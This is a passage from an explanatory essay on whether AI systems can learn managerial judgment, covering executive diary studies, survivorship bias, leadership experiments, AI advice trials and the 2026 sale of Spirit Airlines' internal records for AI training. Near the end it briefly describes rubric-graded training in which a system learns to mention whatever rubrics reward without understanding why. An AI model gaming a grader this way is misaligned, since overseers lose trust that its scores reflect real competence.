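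This produced 42,233 activities with thousands of different combinations of features. To summarize them, Bandiera and colleagues used an algorithm developed for sorting documents by topic. It looks for activities that tend to occur in the same diaries, and describes each executive as a mixture of two extreme patterns:

probability of an activity = (1 − θ) × (its probability in pattern 0) + θ × (its probability in pattern 1)

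The executive's behavior index, θ, is a number between 0 and 1. If one-to-one meetings with suppliers take 8% of the time in pattern 0 and 2% in pattern 1, an executive with an index of 0.25 would spend 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 2% = 6.5% of the time on them. Pattern 0 has more plant visits and more time with production staff and suppliers, usually one at a time. Pattern 1 has more meetings with other top executives and with people from several departments at once. Following Kotter, the researchers call executives near 0 "managers" and those near 1 "leaders". The algorithm had no data on company performance, so the patterns could not have been fitted to it.

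Among companies with the same number of staff and the same capital, an increase of one standard deviation in the index went with about 7% more sales. To test whether productive companies just need or attract leaders, Bandiera and colleagues examined 200 companies with accounts from before and after the current chief executive's appointment. Earlier productivity trends did not predict which type the company hired. Productivity rose more under leaders, but the difference was clear only from the third year. For boards to have been hiring leaders ahead of an improvement that was coming anyway, they would have had to foresee it about three years in advance, which is possible but not very likely.

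The researchers found that a model in which some companies need leaders and others need managers explained the data better than one in which leaders are best everywhere, so the study does not imply that every chief executive should hold more large meetings. They estimated that 17% of companies had the wrong type of chief executive: 36% in Brazil and India and 5% in the four richer countries. Leaders may also have qualities, such as charisma, that make large meetings work, and an executive without them might do worse by copying the calendar. Training an AI executive on such diaries would give it the schedule of meetings but not what anyone said in them.

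### Results that are missing from the data

Even a perfect measure of results would cover only the options people chose. Suppose a company has 100 late projects whose files look alike. The head of operations hears bad news about 40 in conversation and cancels those. Of the 60 she continues, 45 succeed. A system trained on these outcomes would predict a 75% chance of success for any project with such a file. If only 10 of the cancelled projects would have succeeded, the real figure for all 100 is 55%, and the system would continue many projects that she was right to stop. Nobody could find the error in the records, because the cancelled projects have no results.

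Managers' own experience has the same gap. Jerker Denrell, a behavioral scientist at Warwick Business School, has studied how people bias their experience by avoiding whatever turned out badly. A manager who has one bad contract with a good supplier may never use that supplier again, and so never learn that she was unlucky. If she is lucky with a poor supplier, she will order again and discover that the supplier is poor.

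Another gap arises because failed companies disappear from the data. Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) shows that this can make risky practices look good even when they don't improve performance. If 1,000 cautious companies each earn 5%, and half of 1,000 bold companies earn 25% while the other half lose 15% and close, both groups average 5%. But among the surviving companies, the bold ones earn 25% and the cautious ones 5%. A system trained on the survivors would learn to be bold, and half the companies it ran would close.

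Denrell thought of this at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004). The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over skeptics. It struck Denrell that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad project loses the most money when its champion persists and keeps raising more. The bias also occurs inside companies, which promote managers who took risks and succeeded and dismiss those who took risks and failed. The files of failed companies, which some AI developers now buy, could supply some of the missing data on failure.

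The studies of executives probably also include few who ruined a company. Bertrand and Schoar could include only people whom a second large company had hired, and Bandiera and colleagues called only companies that were still active.

Copying only the top performers can mean copying less skilled people. In a simple model of repeated selection by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the survivors first rises and then may fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. *A normative theory of luck* describes another model in which exceptional success can indicate lower skill, because it tends to occur where early luck builds on itself, as when a product sells because it is already popular. A company looking for a manager to copy should therefore be wary of choosing one just for having the best year.

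### How many decisions it takes to recognize skill

Suppose these biases were gone, and that a company could eventually mark every major decision as right or wrong. It would still need a great many decisions to tell a good manager from a lucky one. Take a manager who is right 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The company wants a test that mistakes a coin-tosser for someone different at most 5% of the time, and that recognizes the manager's skill 80% of the time. The number of independent decisions it needs is approximately

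n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At four major decisions a year, 780 decisions take about 195 years. The time falls quickly if the manager is better or decides more often:

| Right decisions | Number needed | At 4 a year | At 1 a week | At 20 a working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
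| 55% | 780 | 195 years | 15 years | 39 days |
| 60% | 194 | 48 years | 3.7 years | 10 days |
| 70% | 47 | 12 years | 11 months | 3 days |

Over a thirty-year career, four decisions a year add up to 120, enough to recognize a manager who is right about 63% of the time. In practice, the labels that mark decisions as right or wrong are also unreliable. If one label in four is wrong, a manager who is right 55% of the time will appear to be right only 52.5% of the time, and the number of decisions needed to recognize that manager quadruples to about 3,100.

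The calculation gives every decision equal weight, regardless of how much it gained or lost. Using the amounts would add information, but one lucky acquisition could then outweigh everything else in a manager's record. The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent, which is optimistic because a single recession can make a whole year of sound decisions look bad.

### Getting more from results

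A company can collect enough decisions by pooling many managers, provided it studies a practice instead of a person. It could ask whether managers who talk to the engineers before believing a schedule make better decisions than those who don't. To detect a difference between 55% and 50%, it would need about 1,565 decisions from each group, which 400 managers on each side would supply in a year. The diary study similarly found a pattern across a thousand executives' weeks that a single week could not have established. The two groups may differ in other ways, as leaders' and managers' companies did, so the comparison still needs care.

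An AI executive's decisions can provide more evidence about its judgment than a single manager's can. If the same system makes four decisions a year at each of 200 companies, all 800 are evidence about one policy. But its copies may also make the same mistake at the same time, and 200 bad results would then be little more evidence than one.

Companies can also use intermediate measures, which are available sooner than profit figures and depend on fewer things. In the billing project, the company will know in ten weeks whether the lead's ten-week estimate was right, long before it knows whether continuing was wise. Such a measure is useful only if it predicts the result that matters. The share-price reactions to sudden deaths predicted later profitability and failure. Meeting a deadline might not predict a project's success, because the lead can meet it by leaving out half the features.

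Frequent small decisions, such as discounts, stock orders and delivery forecasts, produce results fastest. When the choice is close and easy to reverse, the company can choose between the options at random and compare the results. A manager or an AI system could show real skill at such decisions within weeks. But skill at setting discounts may not carry over to knowing when to cancel a project, and with only four cancellations a year, the company would need a long time to find out whether it does.

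## Experiments on managers: measuring the skill and teaching it

Company records can't show how a business would have done under a different manager. Experiments can come closer by randomly assigning each manager to several teams, which can separate the manager's contribution from the quality of the team. The tasks are short and artificial, but they have known right answers, so researchers don't have to wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Other experiments test whether people can learn to manage from instructions, practice, or an AI adviser.

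### Leading people who hold different clues

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested 249 people as leaders. Each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first.

Every team had a puzzle to solve, such as finding the fault in a machine. Each member held some clues that the others lacked, and some clues were irrelevant. Followers could write only to the leader, who had to collect their clues, watch the time and decide. The clues sometimes fit several answers, so the leader divided 100 points among five options and scored higher the closer the division was to the correct one.

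The head of operations does something similar when she combines what she learns from the engineer, the project lead and the accounts. But unlike the followers, who had no reason to hide anything, her project lead has good reason to sound optimistic.

To isolate leadership from puzzle-solving, the researchers worked in three steps:

1. They first tested each leader alone on typing, on unfamiliar reasoning problems (*fluid intelligence*) and on similar puzzles with all the clues supplied.
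2. They predicted each team's score from these "hard skills" and subtracted the prediction from the actual score.
3. They averaged the differences over the leader's six teams.

Since chance decided who was in each team, a leader whose teams keep beating the prediction is probably adding something. Six teams still leave some luck in the average, and luck in either test makes the two look less alike than they are. The standard correction is

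corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. The observed correlation between leaders' scores with human teams and with AI teams was 0.67, and the corrected one was 0.81. After the researchers removed hard skills, the figures were 0.52 and 0.69. The AI version therefore measures much of the same ability, at $23 a person instead of $114.

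Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems correctly, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The researchers also counted what leaders did in the chats. The table gives the difference in leadership score, in standard deviations, that went with one standard deviation more of each behavior:

| Behavior | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 0.09 | 0.03 |
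| Questions asked | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Turns in the conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Use of "we" and "us" | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Good leaders asked more questions and let the conversation go back and forth, but how much they wrote was not clearly related to how well they led. All five behaviors together explained only 14% of the variation in leadership with human teams and 8% with AI teams, so simple counts from a transcript miss most of what made these leaders good. A language model that read the same chats might find more, such as whether a leader asked the right person the right question. The correlations also don't establish that a poor leader would improve by asking more questions.

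In this experiment people led AI agents, so it isn't evidence that an AI executive could lead people. Some leaders found strong human followers better to work with than AI agents, because the human followers filtered information and sometimes suggested a better way to solve the puzzle.

### People who want to be in charge

A related experiment also varied how people became managers. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues put 555 people into teams of one manager and two workers, and gave each manager four randomly drawn teams. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was the lowest of its three subtotals. Only the manager could see that score, and the screen did not show which kind of problem had the lowest subtotal. The manager had to ask the workers and move people to where they were needed.

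A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, after controlling for everyone's skill at the problems. Teams were assigned at random, so boards' choices can't explain this result, though they might explain the results of the studies of chief executives.

A lottery picked the managers in half of the sessions, and in the other half the job went to those who most wanted it. Teams under the volunteers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower. This is weak evidence that volunteers are worse (p = 0.09), but if they are better, the advantage is probably very small. They were also more overconfident than other managers. Volunteers who rated their people skills higher tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of −0.37).

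The volunteers listed an average of 4.1 management skills on LinkedIn, compared with 2.4 for the lottery managers. A developer who used LinkedIn profiles to choose which managers to copy would risk selecting for confidence.

Among the lottery managers, only two measures predicted success, fluid intelligence (a correlation of 0.22) and a test of economic decision-making in which people assign workers to tasks (0.23). A test of reading emotions did not predict success (−0.02), although a similar test correlated 0.45 with success at leading human teams in the puzzle experiment. The two experiments used different tests and tasks, so what counts as "people skills" may depend heavily on the job.

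Weidmann and colleagues also looked for the same skill outside the laboratory. Among 73 of their managers with work histories on LinkedIn, those who did one standard deviation better in the experiment received 0.16 more promotions a year (the average was 0.25). At a South American grocery chain whose headquarters moves managers between stores, they estimated that a manager one standard deviation better raised a store's sales by 25%. This estimate is less certain than the laboratory results, because headquarters did not move managers at random and only about 13% of the 225 managers surveyed had worked in more than one store. Among the 94 managers they could analyze, the economic decision-making test again predicted performance, but fluid intelligence did not.

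Good managers in the laboratory made about half as many monitoring errors as others. A monitoring error was a failure to notice that one kind of problem was falling behind, and the experimenters had deliberately kept that information off the manager's screen. A company could often put it on a dashboard, and an AI executive with the dashboard would need less of this skill than a human manager without one.

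### Practices that can be written down

Some good management can be written down as a list of instructions. Between 2008 and 2010, Bloom and colleagues worked with a global consulting company to run a randomized trial of management consulting, involving 28 plants in 17 Indian weaving firms. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), their first report, describes 38 practices that the consultants taught, such as logging defects by type, servicing looms on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every treated and control plant, then four more months at the treated plants helping to put the practices in place. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the trial for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020).

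Nine years later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. Bloom and colleagues also found a lasting gap in performance. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes trials of business support, puts the gain in looms per employee at 26.7%. The increase in looms and the decrease in workers were not statistically significant separately, which is unsurprising with so few firms.

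None of these practices is tacit, so anyone could copy the list. The firms passed many of them on to their other plants, but few spread to other firms. The most commonly reported reasons for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors had no time. Explicit knowledge was also lost when nobody was there to apply it. An AI executive might keep up such routines better than people do, since it does not resign or get too busy to read the defect log, but someone on the factory floor would still have to fill in the log.

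The trial also tested the list only alongside consultants, who spent months on site adapting it to each plant. Innovation Growth Lab suggests that small improvements after a diagnosis alone may not last as well as large ones made with intensive support. The consultants may have supplied the judgment needed to decide which loom to service first or which defect to ignore that week.

### What leadership courses add

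Organizations also try to teach judgment through courses. Christina Lacerenza and colleagues (2017), in *Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation*, combined results from 335 samples of people who had taken leadership training. They measured the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| What participants thought of the course | 0.63 |
| What they learned | 0.73 |
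| What they did differently at work | 0.82 |
| Results for the organization | 0.72 |

An effect of 0.82 would put the average trained leader ahead of about 79% of untrained ones. Courses tended to work better with feedback, spaced sessions, and a mix of teaching methods, especially practice. This fits the idea that people learn part of the skill only by using it. For example, a participant who rehearses telling a project lead that his dates are unrealistic can get feedback from an instructor on how it came across, which a manual can't provide.

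The comparison between kinds of course is weaker evidence than the overall effect, because courses with more practice may also have had better teachers or keener participants. The overall effect is also less certain than one would expect from the number of samples. Weidmann and colleagues point out that researchers seldom rigorously test whether leadership training causes improvement, partly because they have lacked a good measure of performance. Their test with AI agents could supply one. A company could randomly assign managers to a course, then use the test to check whether their teams solve more puzzles.

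### Feedback that people misread

Practice with feedback does not always teach the right lesson. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), by John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, demonstrated this with a board game about distributing beer. His players included students and business executives. In the game, four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill their orders and place their own with the next player up the chain. Beer usually takes about four weeks to arrive. Players are charged 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe a customer. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on.

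Every player sees their own stock and incoming orders each week, but only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players aren't allowed to talk to each other. In the 11 games that Sterman analyzed, stocks ran out and then piled up, and teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been with a good ordering rule.

Like Bowman with his factory managers, Sterman fitted a rule to the players' decisions:

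order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × cases already on order)

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer ordered but not yet arrived that the player takes into account. The average β was about one third.

Suppose a player is 12 cases short and each week orders enough extra to close the whole gap. If he counts everything on order, he orders 12 extra cases once. If he forgets what is on order, he orders 12 extra every week for the four weeks until the first delivery, 48 in all. If he counts a third of what is on order (a β of one third), he orders 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 extra, or about 29. Real players closed only about a quarter of the gap each week, which reduced the over-ordering, but each player's excess orders still looked like real demand to the next player up the supply chain.

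Afterwards, most players believed that customer demand had gone up and down. They had watched the results of their own orders arrive every week and attributed them to the customers. A manager can make the same mistake on a late software project by adding engineers, seeing no improvement after two weeks, and adding more before the first ones have learned the code.

A system trained to imitate these players would over-order too, although the remedy of subtracting what is already on order is easy to write down. Tests such as CEO-Bench, which puts AI systems in charge of simulated companies, can also include such delays.

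### When to trust a manager's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled intuition in firefighters and others, set out to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough that signs a person can notice are reliably related to what happens next.
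- The person has had enough practice to learn those signs, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Kahneman and Klein warn that people can be as confident in baseless intuitions as in sound ones, so a person's confidence is not a reason to trust their intuition. Skill at one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill at another. A manager could read people well in meetings and still judge acquisitions poorly.

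Three kinds of management decision compare roughly as follows:

| | Regular environment? | Practice with quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine pricing | Mostly, until competitors or customers change | Yes: many decisions, with sales figures in days |
| Hiring | Partly | Limited: results take months, and only for those hired |
| Mergers | Weakly, since each deal differs | No: few deals, and results take years |

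Pricing meets the conditions best, but only for effects that appear soon. A manager can learn in a week how a discount changes sales of printer paper, but will find it much harder to learn whether regular discounts lead customers to wait for the next one.

Feedback on hiring is misleading as well as slow. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He was usually right, because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. A manager who gives her favorite recruits the best projects may also make her predictions come true. A structured test could help. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a store at the grocery chain would raise its sales by 4.6% if it filled a vacancy by scores on the economic decision-making test.

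Few executives complete enough mergers to learn from them. Their intuition about a deal may still draw on real skills, such as telling whether the other side's managers are hiding something, but their overall judgment of it deserves little trust without a separate analysis.

The first condition limits machines as well as people, since no learner can find regularities that don't exist. The second is easier for a machine to meet because it can learn from decisions made at many companies. Kahneman and Klein also note that statistical rules beat people where the signs are weak but real. Hiring may therefore suit an AI executive better than the table suggests, provided its developer has results for a broad range of people, not just those earlier managers liked.

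### AI advice for business owners

An AI adviser could in principle give inexperienced managers knowledge that others learned slowly. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. They gave 322 owners a WhatsApp business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the other 318 written training guides. The owners reported their revenues and profits in repeated surveys.

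The assistant had no detectable effect on average. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it, while among the better performers, those with it did about 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss, which had a p-value of 0.02 after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes, compared with 0.09 for the gain.

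Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference probably came from how they used it. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough business. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their situation. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

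In the customer-support study, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most, but they could send a suggested reply almost unchanged. A shop owner had to choose among a dozen plausible ideas, with little to indicate which ones suited the shop. The assistant knew only what the owner typed, so although it supplied general business knowledge, it could not reliably judge when to apply it either.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one might ask about an owner's margins before suggesting a price cut. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. Newer trials are testing other designs. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes an AI mentor that helps entrepreneurs in Kampala understand their customers. Innovations for Poverty Action is studying a voice chatbot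 with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania.

A newer trial taught managers where to use AI instead of giving them an AI adviser. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 fast-growing startups, all of which received technical training and access to leading AI models. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Compared with the rest, the startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

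As with the Indian weavers, explicit knowledge from other companies made a large difference. But the gains in revenue were largest in the top tenth of startups, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical startup would gain. Startups that had won a place in such a program were probably also better at adapting an example than the weaker shop owners in Kenya.

In *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied AI that performs the work itself. A Chinese e-commerce platform had built AI tools into the software its sellers already used. The tools drew on data from the whole platform and helped with tasks such as writing product descriptions. Adopting them raised small sellers' monthly sales by an estimated 51.6%, and the smallest firms had the largest proportional gains.

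Sellers chose whether to adopt the tools, so some of the gain may reflect differences between adopters and other sellers. However, Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar sellers and got a consistent result from a second method. If the estimate is roughly right, one likely reason for the contrast with Kenya is that these sellers did not have to pick a strategy from a list of suggestions. The platform's designers had already decided which tasks the AI should do, and had sales data from the whole platform to guide them.

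## Workplace records and expert-written tasks that AI developers now buy

Few AI developers can observe thousands of businesses from the inside as that Chinese platform does, so some have begun to buy other companies' internal records. They want the full histories of emails, chats, documents and code, because a finished document rarely shows how people arrived at it. Turing, an AI training company that buys such records, said in December 2025 that existing datasets "fail to capture the texture of real work", according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Public text is also running short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would probably use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

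### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest known purchase came from a bankruptcy. Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026, and on August 14 Google won an auction for its internal data with a bid of $10 million. Google told Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, that the data could help improve its products and AI models. The trade publication PPC Land went through the court filings, which list among other things:

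| Records | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million, from 80,000 accounts, since 2018 |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million |
| Stored documents | about 38 million |
| Software | 30 million lines of code, with 372,585 recorded changes |
| Competitors' fares | 7.3 billion observations, since 2021 |
| Employee records | 175,658, since 1986 |

The sale also included board presentations, budget discussions, financial forecasts and successive drafts of contracts. According to SmarterArticles, a November court filing put the volume much higher, at about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. Google paid about 1.7 cents a message by the earlier count and 0.4 cents by the count in the filing.

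The archive is a nearly complete record of managers' pricing decisions. It contains competitors' fares, Spirit's fares and the bookings that followed. But the base-fare records start only in July 2025, and Spirit filed for bankruptcy that August, so nearly all of them come from a company in serious trouble. A developer could probably work out older prices from ticket transactions, which go back to 2008.

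Spirit held back its customer records, including 15.8 million support chats and 30.9 million recorded calls. The customer-support assistant was trained on chats like these. Google is mostly getting what Spirit's staff wrote to one another, and there is much less evidence about what a system can learn from that.

Google's main rival in the auction was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers and became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. According to the aviation magazine Airways, Spirit's investment banker told the court that Mercor had offered $10 million if it could remove the personal details with its own tools. Mercor was apparently willing to pay about $2.5 million more to do this step itself, perhaps because it could keep more useful detail or do the work more cheaply. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) reports that a third company,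 micro1, bid $12.5 million after the auction had closed and said it would exclude sensitive staff records.

Under the August agreement, Google would pay for the removal of personal details and could choose the firm that did it. The firm also had to preserve "referential integrity", according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*, which means that records about the same person stay linked. If "Employee 4127" replaces an engineer's name everywhere, a reader can still follow him from an email to a code change to a payroll entry.

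The Association of Flight Attendants objected in court that the deal's privacy terms protected customers, although most of the data concerned employees, SiliconANGLE reports. The union also warned that the preserved links could let someone piece together information about individuals or small groups, according to ch-aviation. As a hypothetical example, if the 80,000 account holders were spread evenly over 20 locations, 10 kinds of job and 100 starting months, only four people would share each combination, so one message about a wedding date might identify the sender.

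The union withdrew its objection on November 9, after Google agreed to stricter terms, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17. According to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), Google gave up health data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An assessor chosen together with the union will check the rest, and Google may not try to identify anyone. These terms protect staff much better than the August agreement did, but they also remove some of the clearest examples of managers using judgment about people, such as deciding whether to discipline someone.

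### Failed startups and working companies

Startups sell smaller archives through firms that help them close down. One such firm, SimpleClosure, opened a marketplace in April 2026 where closing companies can list their code, chats, emails and documents. SmarterArticles, drawing on reports in *Forbes* and *MIT Technology Review*, says sellers typically received between $10,000 and $100,000, and that SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 deals by October. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup after two and a half years, got about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace data.

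Sunset, a competitor, bases its valuations on headcount, years in operation, amount of data and how the team used its software tools. None of these measures how good the company's decisions were. Other business data underrepresents failure, and archives of failed startups can correct for that, but a system that simply copied the people in them would learn from managers whose companies mostly did not survive.

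AI developers also make offers to companies that are still operating, though the prices are harder to find. In June 2026 Google invited some developers of popular Android apps to sell it their code and archived projects, without making the amount public. The Swedish journalist Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* that technology companies are paying large sums for internal documents and chats, and that the staff who wrote them may never find out.

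An employer can also collect data from its current staff as they work. Meta tried this but paused the program after a staff revolt, according to The Next Web. Recording what people do on screen would fill some gaps that messages leave. In the billing project, it might show that the head of operations opened last year's status reports before deciding, or that she drafted a cancellation notice and deleted it.

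### One decision in an archive

Suppose the company in the billing example closes and sells its records. The week of the decision might look like this to a buyer:

| Event | In the archive | Missing | Lost with the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the project lead files his status report | His estimate of ten more weeks | What he really expects | His history of early promises, unless one code replaces his name everywhere |
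| Tuesday: an engineer asks the head of operations for five minutes | The request | The talk in the parking lot | That she trusts him more than the lead |
| Wednesday: the finance director asks in chat whether everyone is still comfortable | The question | Whether it was a warning | The director's rank, if job titles go too |
| Thursday: she phones the largest customer's account manager | A 20-minute calendar entry | What they said | Which customer it was, and so which contract is up for renewal |
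| Friday: she writes that the project will run until spring | Her choice and the official reason | Her motives, and the option of cancelling now, which nobody wrote down | Whose objections she could afford to ignore |
| Spring: the company reviews the project | The final cost, if anyone was still keeping records | What would have happened if she had cancelled | Who got the credit or the blame |

How much the last column matters depends on how the names are replaced. If names get new codes in every document, nobody could learn that this lead is always late. If each person keeps the same code throughout, a system could compare the lead's estimates with the real dates. It might also infer who trusts whom, for instance if the manager answers the engineer within minutes but always asks a second person to confirm what the lead tells her.

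A former colleague could recognize all three people from the same pattern. The links that reveal the most about judgment therefore also make the archive hardest to anonymize. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Google has in effect argued in antitrust cases that search data is nearly impossible to anonymize.

### From an archive to a practice environment

A developer can train a model to predict the next word of these messages, but buyers increasingly want to build practice environments, where an AI system attempts a piece of work and gets a grade. Surge AI, which makes them, calls them reinforcement-learning gyms. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, wants archives with varied situations, disagreements and judgment calls, SmarterArticles reports. For the billing project, the steps would be roughly these:

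1. *Reconstruct the situation.* The developer picks a moment, say Friday morning, and gathers everything the head of operations could have read by then. Anything later has to go, including the final cost in a spreadsheet that someone updated in spring.
2. *Rebuild the tools.* The system gets a copy of the inbox, the chat and the project tracker, which it can search. A second model may play the colleagues.
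3. *Set a task.* For example, the system must recommend what to do about the project and write the message announcing it.
4. *Write a rubric.* An expert chooses the criteria and decides how many points each is worth.
5. *Grade many attempts.* A person, or more often another model, scores each attempt against the rubric.
6. *Adjust the system.* Training makes the better attempts more likely.

In one common method, the last step uses a simple comparison:

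training signal = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the same task

If four attempts score 9, 7, 7 and 5 out of 10, the average is 7 and the signals are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Training then makes the system more likely to write something like the first attempt and less likely to write something like the last. If all four get the same score, the system learns nothing from the task.

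Programming tasks often need no rubric, because the developer can run the code. Neither of the two obvious substitutes is good for the billing project. Grading the system by whether it agrees with the manager is imitation again, and she knew about the engineer. Grading it by the project's outcome works only if it makes the same choice she did, because the archive has no results for cancelling it.

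The archive also lacks answers to new questions. A sensible system might ask the engineer whether he plans to stay. The model that plays him has only his messages to draw on, so it must either invent an answer or reply that it has none. If the model's replies are usually unhelpful, the system will learn not to ask people questions, which is close to the opposite of what good leaders did in the puzzle experiments.

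### Tasks and rubrics written by professionals

Developers also pay professionals to write tasks from scratch, often through companies such as Mercor and Surge AI. A former operations director might invent a software project that is behind schedule, draft its accounts and messages, and write a model answer and a rubric. Typically a second professional reviews the work, and the developer tries the task on current models. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the task is of little use for training, as the formula shows.

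Unlike selling archives, writing tasks doesn't expose anyone's private messages, and the author can include context that the archives lack. The conversation in the parking lot can become a note in the file, or something a simulated engineer reveals if the system asks the right question. But as in the scenario tests of managers, the author has already decided which facts matter, so the system gets little practice at noticing them.

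The rubric is a more serious limit. Suppose the author writes this one:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the cost and the delay correctly | 2 |
| Compares the lead's estimate with his earlier ones | 3 |
| Takes the customer's renewal date into account | 2 |
| Makes a clear recommendation and gives reasons | 3 |

One attempt recommends cancelling now and warning the customer before the renewal. Another recommends waiting until spring. Both are clear and cover every item, so both score 10. The head of operations would reject the first at once because she senses that this customer would take a cancellation badly. But because the scores are equal, training can't favor the second.

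The author could add five points for recommending spring. The system would then get this case right, but it might learn from it that waiting is usually best. To teach the judgment itself, the rubric would have to specify when waiting is better than cancelling, and she can't put that into words. The author may also forget criteria they could have stated, as the surgeons forgot many of their decision steps. If Dawes's finding about weights carries over to rubrics, forgotten criteria probably do more harm than badly chosen point values.

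Because the rubric adds up points, an attempt that does everything right but also tells the customer that the engineer is leaving would still score 10, unless the rubric's author thought to subtract points for that. A system trained long enough on rubrics can also learn to mention whatever they usually reward, whether or not it understands why those things matter.

Developers can capture some of an expert's tacit judgment by asking her to choose between complete attempts at a task as well as to write grading criteria. A head of operations who is asked why she preferred one attempt may name something that belongs in the rubric, but her choice can still count as a grade if she can't explain it. This takes far more of an expert's time than writing one rubric for a model to apply thousands of times, which is presumably why rubrics are popular.

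### The case for the trade and the objections to it

Buyers argue that an AI system meant to do office work needs to practice on real office work. The Next Web explains that Spirit's data is attractive because it records a chain of consequences, in which a support ticket leads to emails, a code change, a review and a result. Text from the public web almost never contains the whole chain. An invented company's records might not contain it convincingly either, since few authors would bother to make up the forgotten attachments and half-finished arguments found in a real inbox. Sellers add that the money helps founders and creditors who would otherwise get less.

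None of Google's $10 million goes to the people who wrote the messages. About 17,000 people had lost their jobs. Novaknown reports that the money goes first to the lenders who funded Spirit's bankruptcy, and that Spirit's plan tied its top three executives' payments to how much the asset sales raised.

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the privacy organization EPIC, make the broader privacy case in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. They point out that messages can reveal a person's health, religion or union organizing, and that staff wrote them to do their jobs, with no idea that the messages might be used to train an AI model. They also fear that employers will collect as much data as possible in case they can sell it one day. Lawmakers in Washington state have proposed a bill that would ban sales of workers' records even with names removed, according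 to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

The objection about consent seems right even for a well-anonymized archive, and ignoring it could also make the data worse. A manager who expects her messages to be auctioned has a good reason to write less and discuss more in person. Future archives would then contain even less of what she knew when she made her decisions.

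It is still unclear whether the records teach judgment at all. As of early December 2026, no buyer appears to have published a test comparing workplace archives with the alternatives. Prices are some evidence, but they reflect what buyers hope for, and $10 million is a small sum for Google. A fair test would train copies of the same model on equally expensive sets of tasks, one built from an archive, one written by professionals and one set in a company invented by AI. It would then compare the copies on decisions from a real company that appears in none of the sets. Training another copy on a version of the archive with the links between records broken would measure how much usefulness is lost by protecting the staff properly.

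## AI systems tested in simulated companies

An archive of the billing project can't show what would have happened if the head of operations had cancelled it. In a simulated company, researchers can see the result of whatever the AI system decides, then restart with the same market and try a different decision.

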